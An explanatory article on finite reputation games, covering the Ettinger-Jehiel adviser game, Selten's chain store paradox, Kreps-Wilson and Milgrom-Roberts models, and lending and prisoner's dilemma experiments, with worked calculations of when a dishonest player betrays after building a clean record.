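# Known and Uncertain Horizons and the Timing of Betrayal in Finite Reputation Games

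## An adviser of unknown type, its record and the end of the game

A reputation game is a model of repeated dealing in which one side does not know what the other is really like and has to judge by its past conduct. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. Economists have used such games to study shops that undercut new rivals, borrowers who may not repay, and experts whose advice nobody can check in advance. The basic question is how far to trust an adviser who has been honest and right a hundred times on small matters and now gives advice on a large one.

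A hundred good answers are strong evidence against some kinds of dishonest adviser, but they may be no evidence against a patient deceiver, who would have given the same answers. Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, give a wartime example. German counter-espionage gained control of radio transmitters belonging to the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network, and kept sending Moscow messages, some of them accurate and important, presumably to keep Moscow's confidence until a false message would do most damage. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, the working paper that preceded the article, add that the scheme did not fully succeed, because the network's leader, Leopold Trepper, pretended to cooperate with the Gestapo and got a warning through. Their other example is a waiter who steered the first guest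 at a large table towards a cheaper starter, and the whole table listened when he later recommended the most expensive wine.

### What a clean record proves

A player's *type* is what that player is really like, which only the player knows. The types that matter here are honest and dishonest. *Betrayal* is the first act by which a dishonest player gives up its appearance of honesty for a gain, and a *clean record* is a history with no observed betrayal.

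Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a belief in the light of evidence, takes one line:

posterior odds of honesty = prior odds of honesty × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a one-in-five chance of honesty means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The prior is the belief before seeing the record, and the *posterior* is the belief after seeing it. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the record if the player is honest divided by its probability if the player is dishonest.

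An honest adviser always produces a clean record, so how strongly a clean record suggests honesty depends on how often a dishonest adviser would produce one too. The figures below assume a one-in-five initial chance that the adviser is honest and a record of a hundred truthful answers.

| Chance that a dishonest adviser lies on each small matter | Likelihood ratio after 100 truthful answers | Posterior chance that the adviser is honest |
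|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 10³⁰ | practically 100% |
| 5% | 169 | 98% |
| 1% | 2.7 | 41% |
| 0% | 1 | 20% |

The bottom row shows *pooling*, in which the dishonest type behaves exactly as the honest type would. Behaviour then reveals nothing, so no number of truthful answers would change the 20%. The other rows show *mixing*, in which the dishonest type betrays with some probability between zero and one in a given period. Even a small probability adds up over a long record, as the 5% row shows.

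The receiver cannot look up the left-hand column, so it has to infer what a dishonest adviser would do from that adviser's incentives. The posterior alone does not give the chance of a lie on the large matter, which is the chance that the adviser is dishonest multiplied by the chance that a dishonest adviser lies on this occasion. If the posterior probability of honesty is 41% and any dishonest adviser would certainly lie now, the chance of a lie is 59%, even after a hundred truthful answers.

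### The adviser game

Ettinger and Jehiel reduced the problem to a small game between an adviser and a receiver, called the adviser game here. It derives from a model in Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), in which a person must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions. Sobel's model explains why building a good reputation can be worthwhile and when it is worthwhile to exploit it.

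The adviser game lasts twenty periods, and each period runs as follows:

1. The state of the world is 0 or 1, each with probability one half, whatever happened before. The adviser sees the state and the receiver does not.
2. The adviser sends a message, 0 or 1, which may be true or false.
3. The receiver picks an action, which can be any number between 0 and 1.
4. The receiver learns the state, and with it whether the message was true.

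The receiver earns the period's weight × (1 − squared error), where the error is the gap between its action and the state. A dishonest adviser earns the weight × squared error. The two payoffs add up to the weight, so whatever one side gains the other loses. An honest adviser tells the truth in every period.

The *weight* of a period, also called its *stakes*, measures how much the period counts toward the total payoff. In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, nineteen of the twenty periods have weight 1. The fifth is the *key period*, meaning one whose weight is much larger than the others'. Its weight is 5 in the main version and 10 in a variant. The chance that the adviser is honest is one in five in the main version and one in ten in another variant.

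The *horizon* is the number of periods the dealing will last, or what the players know about that number. In the adviser game, both sides know that there are twenty periods and which one has the highest stakes. In many real relationships, people know neither. If nobody knows which period is the last, a model can replace the fixed number with a *continuation probability*, the chance that another period will follow the current one. If large matters arise without notice, a dishonest adviser cannot plan to betray on a particular date, but it can follow a *threshold rule* and betray the first time the stakes reach a fixed level.

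As a simplification, the adviser in this game always sees the state, so a false message is always a lie. Real advisers make mistakes, so a single wrong answer from one is much weaker evidence of dishonesty than it is in the game.

**How far to follow the message.** Let *q* be the receiver's believed chance that the message is a lie, and let *d* be the distance between the message and the action. If the message is true, the error is *d*. If it is a lie, the error is 1 − *d*. The expected squared error is then

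(1 − *q*)*d*² + *q*(1 − *d*)² = (*d* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The receiver controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when *d* = *q*, so its best distance from the message equals the believed chance of a lie. A receiver who hears "1" and believes there is a 10% chance of a lie should choose 0.9. The receiver learns the state at the end of the period whatever it chooses, so it has no reason to give up anything today for better information tomorrow.

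At distance *d*, a dishonest adviser's payoff is weight × (1 − *d*)² from lying and weight × *d*² from telling the truth, a difference of weight × (1 − 2*d*). At a distance of 0.1, a lie yields 0.81 and the truth 0.01 in an ordinary period, compared with 4.05 and 0.05 in the key period. The gain from lying is greatest when trust is high and the weight is large, which is why waiting is attractive. Once the distance passes one half, the difference becomes negative and a dishonest adviser does better by telling the truth, because a receiver that suspicious leans towards the opposite of what it hears.

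An honest adviser never lies, so a single lie reduces the posterior probability of honesty to zero, and no later good conduct can raise it. The receiver now knows that it faces an opponent. If the receiver thought a lie less likely than not in the last period, it would stay within one half of the message, and the adviser would then lie for certain, so the belief would be wrong. If it thought a lie more likely than not, the adviser would tell the truth for certain, and the belief would again be wrong. The only consistent belief is therefore that a lie has probability one half. The adviser lies half the time, the receiver chooses 0.5, and the message carries no information.

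The same holds in the period before, since nothing either side does there can change how the last one goes, and so on back to the period after the lie. Both sides therefore guess in every period after the lie, and the adviser earns a quarter of each period's weight and the receiver three quarters. If an adviser lies in the key period and both sides guess in the remaining fifteen, the adviser earns 3.75 from those fifteen periods.

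### Selten's chain store

This kind of reasoning, which starts at the end of a game and works back to the beginning, is called *backward induction*. Its most famous result, which hardly anyone likes, comes from *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978) by the German economist Reinhard Selten.

A chain store has branches in twenty towns. In each town one potential competitor decides, in turn and in view of the others, whether to enter the market or stay out. If a competitor enters, the store can fight it with a price war or acquiesce and share the market. The payoffs here are one case of the general form in Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982). If a competitor stays out, it gets 0 and the store gets 2. If it enters and the store acquiesces, the competitor gets 0.5 and the store gets 0. If it enters and the store fights, the competitor loses 0.5 and the store loses 1.

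With a single town, the competitor enters because it foresees that the store will then acquiesce, which gives the store 0 rather than the −1 it would get from fighting. There is also a *Nash equilibrium* in which the store threatens to fight and the competitor believes the threat and stays out, since neither side would gain by changing its own plan alone. Kreps and Wilson discard this equilibrium because the store would not carry out its threat if the competitor entered.

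With twenty towns, common sense recommends a fight. A store that fights the first three competitors loses 3. If the remaining seventeen then stay away, it gains 34, whereas acquiescing everywhere brings 0. Backward induction leads to the opposite conclusion:

- In the twentieth town there is nobody left to frighten, so the store acquiesces. The competitor knows this and enters, whatever happened before.
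- In the nineteenth town a fight costs 1 and cannot change what happens in the twentieth. The store acquiesces, and the competitor enters.
- The same argument applies to the eighteenth town, and to every earlier one back to the first.

All twenty competitors enter, and the store never fights. The argument depends on everybody knowing which town is last and what the store's motives are.

Selten called the gap between this result and plausible behavior a "disturbing disagreement". Kaneko and Ishikawa (2023), in *A Resolution of the Centipede Paradox*, quote his remark that he would follow deterrence himself if he were the store. In his experience, mathematically trained people granted that the induction was valid, but "they refuse to accept it as a guide to practical behavior".

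The refusal is easier to understand in the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced and which Kaneko and Ishikawa analyse. Two players take turns either to stop the game or to let it continue, for up to a hundred moves, and the payoffs grow as play continues. If both continue to the end, each gets 202. But the player with the last move can get 203 by stopping, which would leave the other with 197, so the other would rather stop one move earlier and take 198. The same reasoning applies at every earlier move, so the first player stops at once and each gets 2. No step contains an error, yet the conclusion depends on what would happen at the hundredth move, which the same conclusion implies the players never reach.

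Selten's own explanation was limited rationality. He suggested that people decide on several levels and do not always act on their insight into the rational solution. Trockel (1986) treated the problem more abstractly, as the question of whether a threat against entrants can be rational at all. A model for that question may leave out much about real markets and prices. If that is the right question, an appeal to human limits does not answer it.

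### What doubt about types changes

Another reply was that the induction is sound but real competitors could seldom accept its starting premise. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, argued that a player should assign probabilities to every later choice and work backwards from those. Kreps and Wilson credit him as the first to see that Selten's model lacked uncertainty about the other player. A competitor may not know the store's costs, or whether its owner enjoys fighting.

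The induction relied on a fight in the nineteenth town being useless, because the twentieth competitor had already made up its mind. That no longer holds if a few stores really do prefer fighting to giving way. The twentieth competitor's decision then depends on its posterior belief about the store, which depends on what it saw the store do. Giving way would show that the store is not one of the fighters, so fighting leaves the competitor unsure. Kreps and Wilson proved that even a very small initial doubt can then deter nearly all competitors in a long series, until close to the end.

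In the adviser game, a dishonest adviser earns more when the receiver is unsure of its type. Suppose that in the key period, after four truthful messages, the receiver thinks the adviser is honest with probability 0.8. A dishonest adviser that is certain to lie then faces a distance of 0.2 and earns 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, compared with only 1.25 if the receiver already knew it was dishonest.

Waiting for the key period is a good plan for a dishonest adviser only as long as the receiver does not expect it. If every dishonest adviser waited and the receiver knew it, four truthful messages would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the chance of honesty would still be one in five. The receiver would then choose a distance of 0.8, and the lie would bring 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, while telling the truth would bring 3.2.

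The adviser's plan thus depends on the receiver's belief, and the belief depends on the plan, so a solution has to determine both together. The usual solution is *sequential equilibrium*, which Kreps and Wilson devised. It consists of strategies and beliefs such that each player does its best at every point and beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule. The definition excludes the store's empty threat because "every point" includes points that the players would never reach if they kept to their plans. Ettinger and Jehiel prove that the adviser game has exactly one sequential equilibrium for any weight of the key period and any initial share of honest advisers, and in the versions they solved it involves mixing.

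They also point out a difference between the two games that affects the timing of betrayal. A store that passes for a fighter earns 2 from every competitor that stays away, so it would gladly keep up the pretence for ever. A dishonest adviser that passes for honest earns only the square of a small distance, which is close to nothing, so its reputation is worth something only in the period in which it lies.

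## When the last period is known

Kreps and Wilson kept Selten's chain store game, except that the competitors now think the store may be *tough*, meaning that it would rather fight than share a market. A tough store gets 0 from a price war and −1 from acquiescing, so it fights whoever enters. A *weak* store has the payoffs of Selten's original. The tough store corresponds to the honest adviser and the weak store to the dishonest one. A weak store betrays when it first acquiesces, because it saves the cost of a fight and reveals that it is weak.

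### The equilibrium, worked from the end

Let *n* be the number of periods left, including the current one, so the last period is *n* = 1. Let *p* be the competitor's belief that the store is tough, and let *b* be the competitor's profit from entering without a fight, which is 0.5 in the example used so far. A competitor that enters and is fought gets *b* − 1. If the chance of a fight is *f*, entering is worth *b* − *f* on average, so the competitor enters when *f* is below *b*.

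In the last period a weak store has no reason to fight. Only a tough store would, so *f* equals *p*, and the competitor enters if *p* is below *b*.

With two periods left, a weak store might fight to keep the last competitor away. Suppose *p* is below *b*. If weak stores always fought, the last competitor would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway, so a weak store would lose 1 for no benefit. If weak stores never fought, a fight would prove that the store was tough and the last competitor would stay out, so a weak store could give up 1 to gain 2. Neither is an equilibrium, so the weak store mixes, fighting just often enough that the belief after a fight is exactly *b*. This leaves the last competitor indifferent. That competitor stays out half the time, which makes the expected gain from a fight equal to the loss of 1.

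Because a tough store always fights, Bayes' rule puts the belief after a fight at *p*/*f*. For this to equal *b*, the chance of a fight must be *p*/*b*. The competitor with two periods left therefore stays out if *p*/*b* is greater than *b*, which means if *p* is greater than *b*². Repeating the argument one period earlier gives *b*³, and so on. The full equilibrium has three parts:

- **Competitors.** With *n* periods left, a competitor stays out if *p* > *bⁿ* and enters if *p* < *bⁿ*. If the two are equal, it stays out with probability 1/2, which is 1 divided by the 2 that the store earns when nobody enters.
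- **The weak store.** It acquiesces in the last period. In earlier periods it fights for certain if *p* ≥ *bⁿ*⁻¹. Otherwise it fights with probability *p*(1 − *bⁿ*⁻¹) / ((1 − *p*)*bⁿ*⁻¹).
- **Beliefs.** If the weak store was mixing, a fight raises the belief to *bⁿ*⁻¹. Acquiescing reduces it to zero for good. If nobody enters, or if both types would have fought, the belief does not move.

Kreps and Wilson work out the equilibrium for a prior of 0.1 and *b* = 0.5. The table is for a store that has never acquiesced and, in the last two rows, has fought each time.

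| Periods left | Threshold *bⁿ* | Belief that the store is tough | Competitor | Weak store, if a competitor enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.10 | stays out | fights for certain |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.10 | stays out | fights for certain |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.10 | stays out | fights with probability 7/9 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.10 | enters | fights with probability 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | enters half the time | fights with probability 1/3 |
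| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | enters half the time | acquiesces |

No competitor enters until three periods are left. With four left, a weak store would already give in to an entrant some of the time, but the chance of a fight is still 80%, high enough to keep competitors out. With three left, the belief of 0.10 is below the threshold of 0.125 for the first time, and the competitor enters. The chance of a fight is now 40%, made up of 10% from a tough store and 30% from a weak one that fights one time in three. If the store fights, the belief rises to 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. A second fight, with two periods left, raises it to 0.50. Each fight triples the odds that the store is tough, because a tough store is three times as likely to fight as a weak one.

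These probabilities also show when a weak store betrays. It acquiesces in the third-to-last period in 24 of 36 cases, in the second-to-last in 4, and in the last in 7. In the remaining case it fights twice, the last competitor stays away, and the store never acquiesces. Betrayal is thus most likely at the start of the final stretch.

### Ten periods or a thousand

The three rules do not depend on the total number of periods. A competitor needs only *p* and the number of periods left, and *p* is still 0.10 when the final stretch begins. In a ten-period game, the first seven competitors stay out and the last three periods go as in the table. In a thousand-period game, the first 997 stay out and the last three periods go the same way. The weak store expects to earn 14 in the short game and 1,994 in the long one, all of it before the final stretch. If the competitors knew it was weak, it would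 expect to earn nothing in either game.

The length of the final stretch depends on the prior and on *b*. With *b* at 0.5, entry becomes possible in the last three periods for a prior of one in ten, the last six for one in a hundred, the last nine for one in a thousand, and only the last 19 for one in a million. Each halving of the prior adds about one period. A more tempting market has a larger effect. With a prior of one in ten, raising *b* to 0.9 lengthens the stretch from three periods to 21, because a competitor with little to lose from a fight needs much stronger evidence before it stays out.

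Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached the same result from different assumptions. In their model, competitors believe there is a tiny chance that the store always fights and a tiny chance that it never does. Any other store loses money by fighting in a single market, but some lose less than others. Such a store fights only if its costs are below a cut-off, which falls as fewer markets remain and does not depend on how many there were at the start.

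Their model also limits how many competitors will enter against a store that always fights, however many markets it serves. If every competitor could earn at least 0.75 elsewhere, 1 from entering unopposed and 0 from entering and being fought, at most four would enter when the prior odds of a habitual fighter are one in a thousand, nine when they are one in a million, and fourteen when they are one in a billion.

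The same four economists then applied the idea to cooperation in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982). In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Backward induction leads to defection in every round when the number of rounds is fixed. In the paper's model, one player believes there is a small probability that the other follows *tit-for-tat*, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's previous move.

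Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 1 and mutual defection 0, while defecting against a cooperator pays 1.5 and leaves the cooperator with −1. A player who only pretends to follow tit-for-tat can gain at most 1.5 by dropping the pretence, because both sides defect in every later round once the pretence is exposed. If the player keeps pretending, its expected payoff grows with the number of rounds left, because the other player can always secure a share of the gains from cooperation by cooperating until the first betrayal, and a pretender who copies the other's moves earns almost as much as the other does. If the prior probability that the player really follows tit-for-tat is one in ten, a pretender therefore keeps to tit-for-tat whenever more than 72 rounds remain, whether the game has a hundred rounds or a thousand.

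That figure is an upper bound, and Kreps and colleagues concede that their bounds are loose. Even if the other player is certain to follow tit-for-tat, the formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds, though defection should occur only in the last one.

### Loans and advice

In the chain store game, the clean record before the final stretch is almost empty, because nobody enters and the store never has to act. The record is fuller in the eight-period lending game that Camerer and Weigelt (1988) designed for *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*. In each period a lender decides whether to make a loan, and a borrower who receives one repays or defaults. Most borrowers gain from defaulting, but a few have payoffs that favor repaying.

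Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the payoffs for the sessions in which a third of borrowers were honest in this sense. The lender gets 40 if the borrower repays, −100 if the borrower defaults and 10 if it makes no loan. A dishonest borrower gets 60 from repaying, 150 from defaulting and 10 without a loan. A lender therefore breaks even when the chance of default is 3 in 14. Working back from the last period as before gives this schedule for a borrower who has repaid every loan:

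| Period | Lender's belief that the borrower is honest | Chance that a dishonest borrower repays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 0.33 | 100% |
| 4 | 0.33 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 65% |
| 6 | 0.49 | 58% |
| 7 | 0.62 | 44% |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0% |

From period 5 onwards, the lender makes another loan with probability 9/14, which makes the borrower indifferent between repaying and defaulting. If a lender refuses, no later lender makes a loan, because a borrower without credit cannot improve its record.

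In a game of a thousand periods, the borrower would be certain to repay the first 995 loans before it began to mix. Those repayments have a likelihood ratio of 1, so the lender still puts the chance of honesty at one in three. It is right to keep lending because the next repayment is also certain. Four more repayments in the final stretch would raise the belief to 0.79. A lender who counted repayments without considering when they happened would give too much weight to the early ones and too little to the late ones.

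In the adviser game, with a weight of 1 on all twenty periods and the prior still at one in five, a dishonest adviser mixes between truth and lies from the first period, whereas a dishonest borrower is certain to act honestly at the start. If the adviser were certain to tell the truth at the start, the receiver would follow its message exactly, and a lie would bring 1 at once and a quarter in each later period. Waiting one period to lie would bring nothing now and at most 1 in the next period, so the adviser would lose at least a quarter by waiting.

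| Period | Belief that the adviser is honest, after only true messages | Chance that a dishonest adviser lies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 53% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 57% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.78 | 80% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 100% |

After five true messages the receiver knows that the adviser is honest, and this would be true even in a game of a thousand periods. In this version, the known last period has no effect on betrayal.

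The borrower is in the same position as the chain store. It earns 60 from every loan it repays, so it postpones default until few such gains remain. The adviser gains almost nothing from its reputation until it lies, so it has no reason to wait when the stakes are equal.

### What people do

Camerer and Weigelt had people play the eight-period lending game many times. Once the players had gained experience, they behaved roughly as in the sequential equilibrium, with repayment early on and more defaults later. But dishonest borrowers repaid more often, and until later in the game, than in the equilibrium.

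Camerer and Weigelt explain the gap by supposing that lenders came to the experiment suspecting that some borrowers would repay even if the experimenters had not paid them to prefer repayment. The data fit if lenders put the chance of this at 0.17, which Camerer and Weigelt call a "homemade" prior. In the schedule above, adding 0.17 to the prior of 0.33 would delay the first possible default from period 4 to period 6.

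This explanation is reasonable, but a figure chosen to fit the data needs a test on other data. A later experiment with the same parameters produced much the same results. When the experimenters changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour changed in a direction that the theory did not predict and homemade priors could not explain. Schmidt fitted several modified versions of the equilibrium to data from different experiments. Some explained the departures well within one experiment, but the size of the modification needed varied between designs. Sequential equilibrium with an adjustable prior therefore describes the general shape of behaviour in this game, but it is much less reliable for predicting the period in which a particular borrower will default.

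Results from the prisoner's dilemma are similarly mixed. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the tit-for-tat model and judged it a good predictor of behavior. Players cooperated more in repeated games than in single ones, and more in early rounds than in late ones. However, these averages can hide differences between individuals. In a similar experiment, only a quarter of players behaved as the reputation model requires, and players cooperated more than it predicts.

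Selten and Stoecker (1986), in *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, had 35 people play 25 games with a known end, each lasting ten rounds against a new anonymous opponent. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end and then defected. Over the later games, the round in which they planned to defect gradually moved earlier.

Selten and Stoecker explained the creep toward earlier defection with a simple rule of learning. Players who defected later than their opponent, or in the same round, tend to plan an earlier defection next time. Players who defected first may decide that they could have waited longer. Selten and Stoecker estimated the strength of these tendencies for each person from the first twenty games and used the estimates to predict the last five, with some success.

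Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed earlier experiments that had seemed to disagree about whether experience reduces cooperation. They also ran a new experiment with games of four and eight rounds and two sets of payoffs. Cooperation at the start depended on the payoffs and the length of the game, although backward induction implies that there should be none in any version. With experience, players settled on cooperating up to a certain round, as long as the other side did, and defecting after that. The first defection came earlier in every version as players gained experience. Simulations of further learning help explain why this process can be very slow.

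These results agree with the 1982 models that betrayal gathers near a known end and that most early rounds are peaceful. The creep toward earlier betrayal is harder to interpret. In the reputation models, players with a given prior begin the final stretch at the same distance from the end every time. The creep would fit these models if players learned that sincere cooperators were rarer than they had thought, because a lower prior makes the final stretch longer. But Selten and Stoecker's rule produces the same movement in players who never think about types. When players have been through many such endings, it is safer to expect betrayal earlier than the first few endings would suggest.

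### What the theory takes for granted

The 1982 models assume that the last period is *common knowledge*: everybody knows which period it is, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible between two rational players, with no tit-for-tat type in the model.

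The same fragility affects knowledge of types. Milgrom and Roberts give an example with one store, two competitors and three equally likely situations. The store always fights in situation A and would rather share the market in B and C. The competitor that moves first knows which situation it is in. The competitor that moves second can recognise C but cannot tell A from B. The store can recognise A but cannot tell B from C.

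A fight costs the store 0.2, and a market without entry is worth 1 to it. Each competitor gets 0.8 by staying out, 1 by entering unopposed and 0 if it meets a fight. Suppose the store is weak and the first competitor enters. If the store shares the market, the second competitor learns that it is weak and enters too. If the store fights, the second competitor still enters in C, but in B it cannot rule out that the store is tough, so entering is worth only 0.5 and it stays out. The store cannot tell B from C, so fighting brings 1 half the time at a cost of 0.2, an average gain of 0.3. The store would therefore fight, and the first competitor foresees this and stays out.

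In situation C, both competitors know that the store is weak, but the threat still works because the store does not know that the second competitor knows. Cooperation can survive in the same way. Kreps and colleagues describe a player who knows that the other is not a tit-for-tat player but pretends to be deceived, because both earn more while the pretence continues.

The models also assume that nobody makes a mistake, so one default proves a borrower dishonest. Schmidt dropped this assumption by having a small share of moves chosen at random from the two possible actions. An honest borrower then sometimes defaults by accident, so a single default no longer reduces the lender's belief in its honesty to zero. This helps honest borrowers who slip, but it also helps dishonest ones. If one move in ten is random, a dishonest borrower with two periods left can default on purpose and still get the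 last loan, provided the lender thinks the probability that it is honest is above about 0.99. Schmidt also proves that, in the second-last period, a dishonest borrower can always intend to repay only at one particular level of belief. At any other level, if dishonest borrowers always intended to repay, the lender would learn nothing from a default, so the borrower would lose nothing by defaulting.

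Patience also matters. If a weak store values a payoff next period at less than a third of the same payoff now, it gives way to the first competitor that enters, however many are still to come.

The most consequential assumption concerns the honest type. In all these models, chance sets a player's type before play begins, and the type never changes. The models therefore leave out a borrower who repays sincerely for years and then comes under financial pressure. Long cooperation also depends on how the honest type behaves. In the prisoner's dilemma, a small chance that the other player follows tit-for-tat is enough to produce it. But if one player has only the ordinary payoffs, and the only doubt is whether the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator, both defect in every round. Kreps and colleagues found that cooperation can last until near the end only if this kind of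 doubt exists on both sides, and even then it is only one of several possible equilibria.

Milgrom and Roberts note that competitors could also suspect the store of being the kind that fights until exactly *k* markets remain and then stops, for any *k*. The equilibrium keeps its general form as long as the chance that the store always fights does not vanish. Kreps and Wilson, however, suspected without proving it that an analyst could derive almost any behaviour from a long game by choosing the small initial doubt cleverly enough. They found nothing in game theory to guide that choice.

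## When one known period counts for more than the rest

In the chain store and lending games, every period counts equally, so a dishonest player planning its betrayal only has to consider when the game ends. But in many dealings, both sides know that one occasion matters more than the others. Ettinger and Jehiel mention politicians, who grow more anxious to look competent and trustworthy as an election approaches, and new employees, who miss far fewer days of work during probation than after it.

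### Sobel's theory of credibility

Sobel concludes that, where only actions can show reliability, people become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information or performing useful services. This gives people a reason to stay in long arrangements without a binding contract. It also gives some of them a reason to cash in by giving up their whole reputation for one profitable betrayal. Salonen and Wiberg's *Reputation Pays* (1987) argues similarly that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend in order to have better opportunities later, and that the partnership lasts until someone cashes in.

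In the adviser game, a dishonest adviser who tells the truth gives up a gain proportional to the period's weight, so they have less reason to tell the truth about an important matter than about a small one. When later matters are more important, they have more reason to tell the truth now, because being believed later is worth more. How much a clean record proves about an adviser's honesty depends on the balance between these two effects.

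This balance does not arise in the same way in games where the gains from imitation make up for the losses. Salonen and Wiberg describe a board that fills a one-period post five times. A safe candidate is worth 0.5 to the board. An abler candidate is worth 1 if he follows the policy the board wants and 0 if he follows the opposite one. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the abler candidate shares its aims. If he does not, he gets 2 in office if he follows the board's policy and 3 if he follows his own, and he gets 1 out of office.

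In the equilibrium that Salonen and Wiberg construct, this secret dissenter follows the board's policy for the first three periods, half the time in the fourth, and never in the fifth. He expects to earn 10 in all, compared with 5 if the board knew his views from the start. Each period of pretending brings him 2, more than he would get after exposure, so he puts off betrayal until he has little left to lose. Salonen and Wiberg suggest that a well-paid post can keep a potential revolutionary quiet for a very long time without changing his opinions.

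The dishonest adviser has no such salary. In the twenty-period game, the weights add up to 24 when the key period has weight 5. A dishonest adviser that always told the truth and had the receiver's complete trust would earn nothing, while one that the receiver knew to be dishonest from the start would earn a quarter of 24, or 6. Imitating an honest adviser throughout is therefore worse for it than being exposed from the start, which is not true of the weak store in Kreps and Wilson's model.

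### Two periods, worked through

The smallest game with a key period has two periods, the first with weight 1 and the second with weight *w*. Suppose the adviser is equally likely to be honest or dishonest. The following example and its figures were calculated from the rules of the adviser game, not taken from a published paper.

Let *p* be the chance that a dishonest adviser lies at once.

1. In the first period the receiver puts the chance of a lie at *p*/2, since half of all advisers are dishonest, and it chooses that distance from the message.
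2. A dishonest adviser that lies at once earns (1 − *p*/2)². The receiver then knows its type, both sides guess in the second period, and the adviser earns another *w*/4.
3. A dishonest adviser that tells the truth earns only (*p*/2)² in the first period. By Bayes' rule, the belief that it is honest rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − *p*).
4. That belief is at least one half, so in the second period the receiver stays within one half of the message and a dishonest adviser lies for certain. The distance is 1 − 1/(2 − *p*), so the lie earns *w*/(2 − *p*)².

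The adviser mixes only if lying at once and waiting earn the same:

(1 − *p*/2)² + *w*/4 = (*p*/2)² + *w*/(2 − *p*)²

The two squares on the left and right that do not involve *w* differ by exactly 1 − *p*, so the condition becomes

1 − *p* = *w* [1/(2 − *p*)² − 1/4]

The left side is what the sender loses today by telling the truth. The right side is how much more the sender gains tomorrow by lying to a receiver that still has some trust than by guessing against one that has none. As *p* goes from 0 to 1, the left side falls from 1 to 0 and the right side rises from 0 to three quarters of *w*, so the two sides are equal at exactly one value of *p* for each *w*.

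| Weight of the second period | Chance that a dishonest adviser lies at once | Likelihood ratio of a clean first period | Belief that the adviser is honest after it | Chance that the second message is a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 3.1 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 0.51 | 0.49 |

The larger the known later stake, the less a clean record from a small period shows about honesty. In every row, the receiver has seen one true message in a period of weight 1. That message triples the odds of honesty when the second period counts no more than the first. It raises them by a third when the second period counts ten times as much, and barely changes them when it counts a hundred times as much. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so the third row also applies to an adviser with a clean record at weight 10 who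 faces a decision of weight 100.

Even in the last row, a few dishonest advisers lie at once. If all of them waited, a true first message would leave the belief at one half, the receiver would choose a distance of 0.5 in the key period, and a lie there would earn *w*/4. An adviser exposed by an early lie would also earn *w*/4 in the key period, so lying early would gain a full point without reducing the later payoff. A dishonest adviser therefore gains from waiting only because others sometimes lie early.

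A high enough starting belief can remove this remaining evidence. If the receiver's starting belief in the adviser's honesty, *h*, is above one half, a dishonest adviser is certain to wait whenever *w* is at least 1/(*h*² − 1/4). The second period must weigh about nine times as much as the first at a starting belief of 60%, 2.6 times as much at 80%, and 1.8 times as much at 90%. At or above these weights, the dishonest type pools with the honest one in the first period, so a clean record does not change the receiver's belief. If the starting belief is below one half, a dishonest adviser is never certain to wait, however large *w* is, because a receiver that had learned nothing would still not trust it in the second period.

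### Four small periods before the large one

Ettinger and Jehiel solved the twenty-period game for the versions they tested in the laboratory. As in the two-period game, what the adviser loses by telling the truth in one period must equal what it gains in the next from being trusted. The table compares their solutions with the equal-weight version from the discussion of known endings.

| Version | Chance that a dishonest adviser lies in periods 1, 2, 3 and 4, if it has not lied before | Chance that it reaches period 5 with a clean record | Belief in honesty after four true messages |
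|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, one in five honest | 53%, 57%, 64%, 80% | 1.5% | 0.95 |
| Period 5 has weight 5, one in five honest | 48%, 46%, 39%, 20% | 14% | 0.65 |
| Period 5 has weight 10, one in five honest | 47%, 43%, 33%, 13% | 18% | 0.58 |
| Period 5 has weight 5, one in ten honest | 50%, 49%, 48%, 44% | 7.5% | 0.60 |

In every version, a dishonest adviser that has told the truth four times always lies in the fifth period. When all periods count equally, the chance of a first lie rises from period to period. When one key period counts for more, the chance falls as that period approaches, because an adviser that has already told the truth three times has little reason to waste that record by lying just before the key period.

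Given these chances, the receiver's best distances for the first five periods are 0.39, 0.31, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.35 in the main version, where the weight is 5 and one adviser in five is honest. A receiver who reasons correctly trusts the adviser more each period through period 4, then abruptly becomes cautious in period 5, the key period, although the adviser's conduct has not changed. The receiver is more confident in the adviser's honesty in period 5 than in period 4, but the risk of betrayal is also higher because the remaining dishonest advisers have all been waiting for this period.

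The fifteen periods after the key period don't affect the equilibrium in the first five. A dishonest adviser has always lied by the end of period 5, and after that both sides guess.

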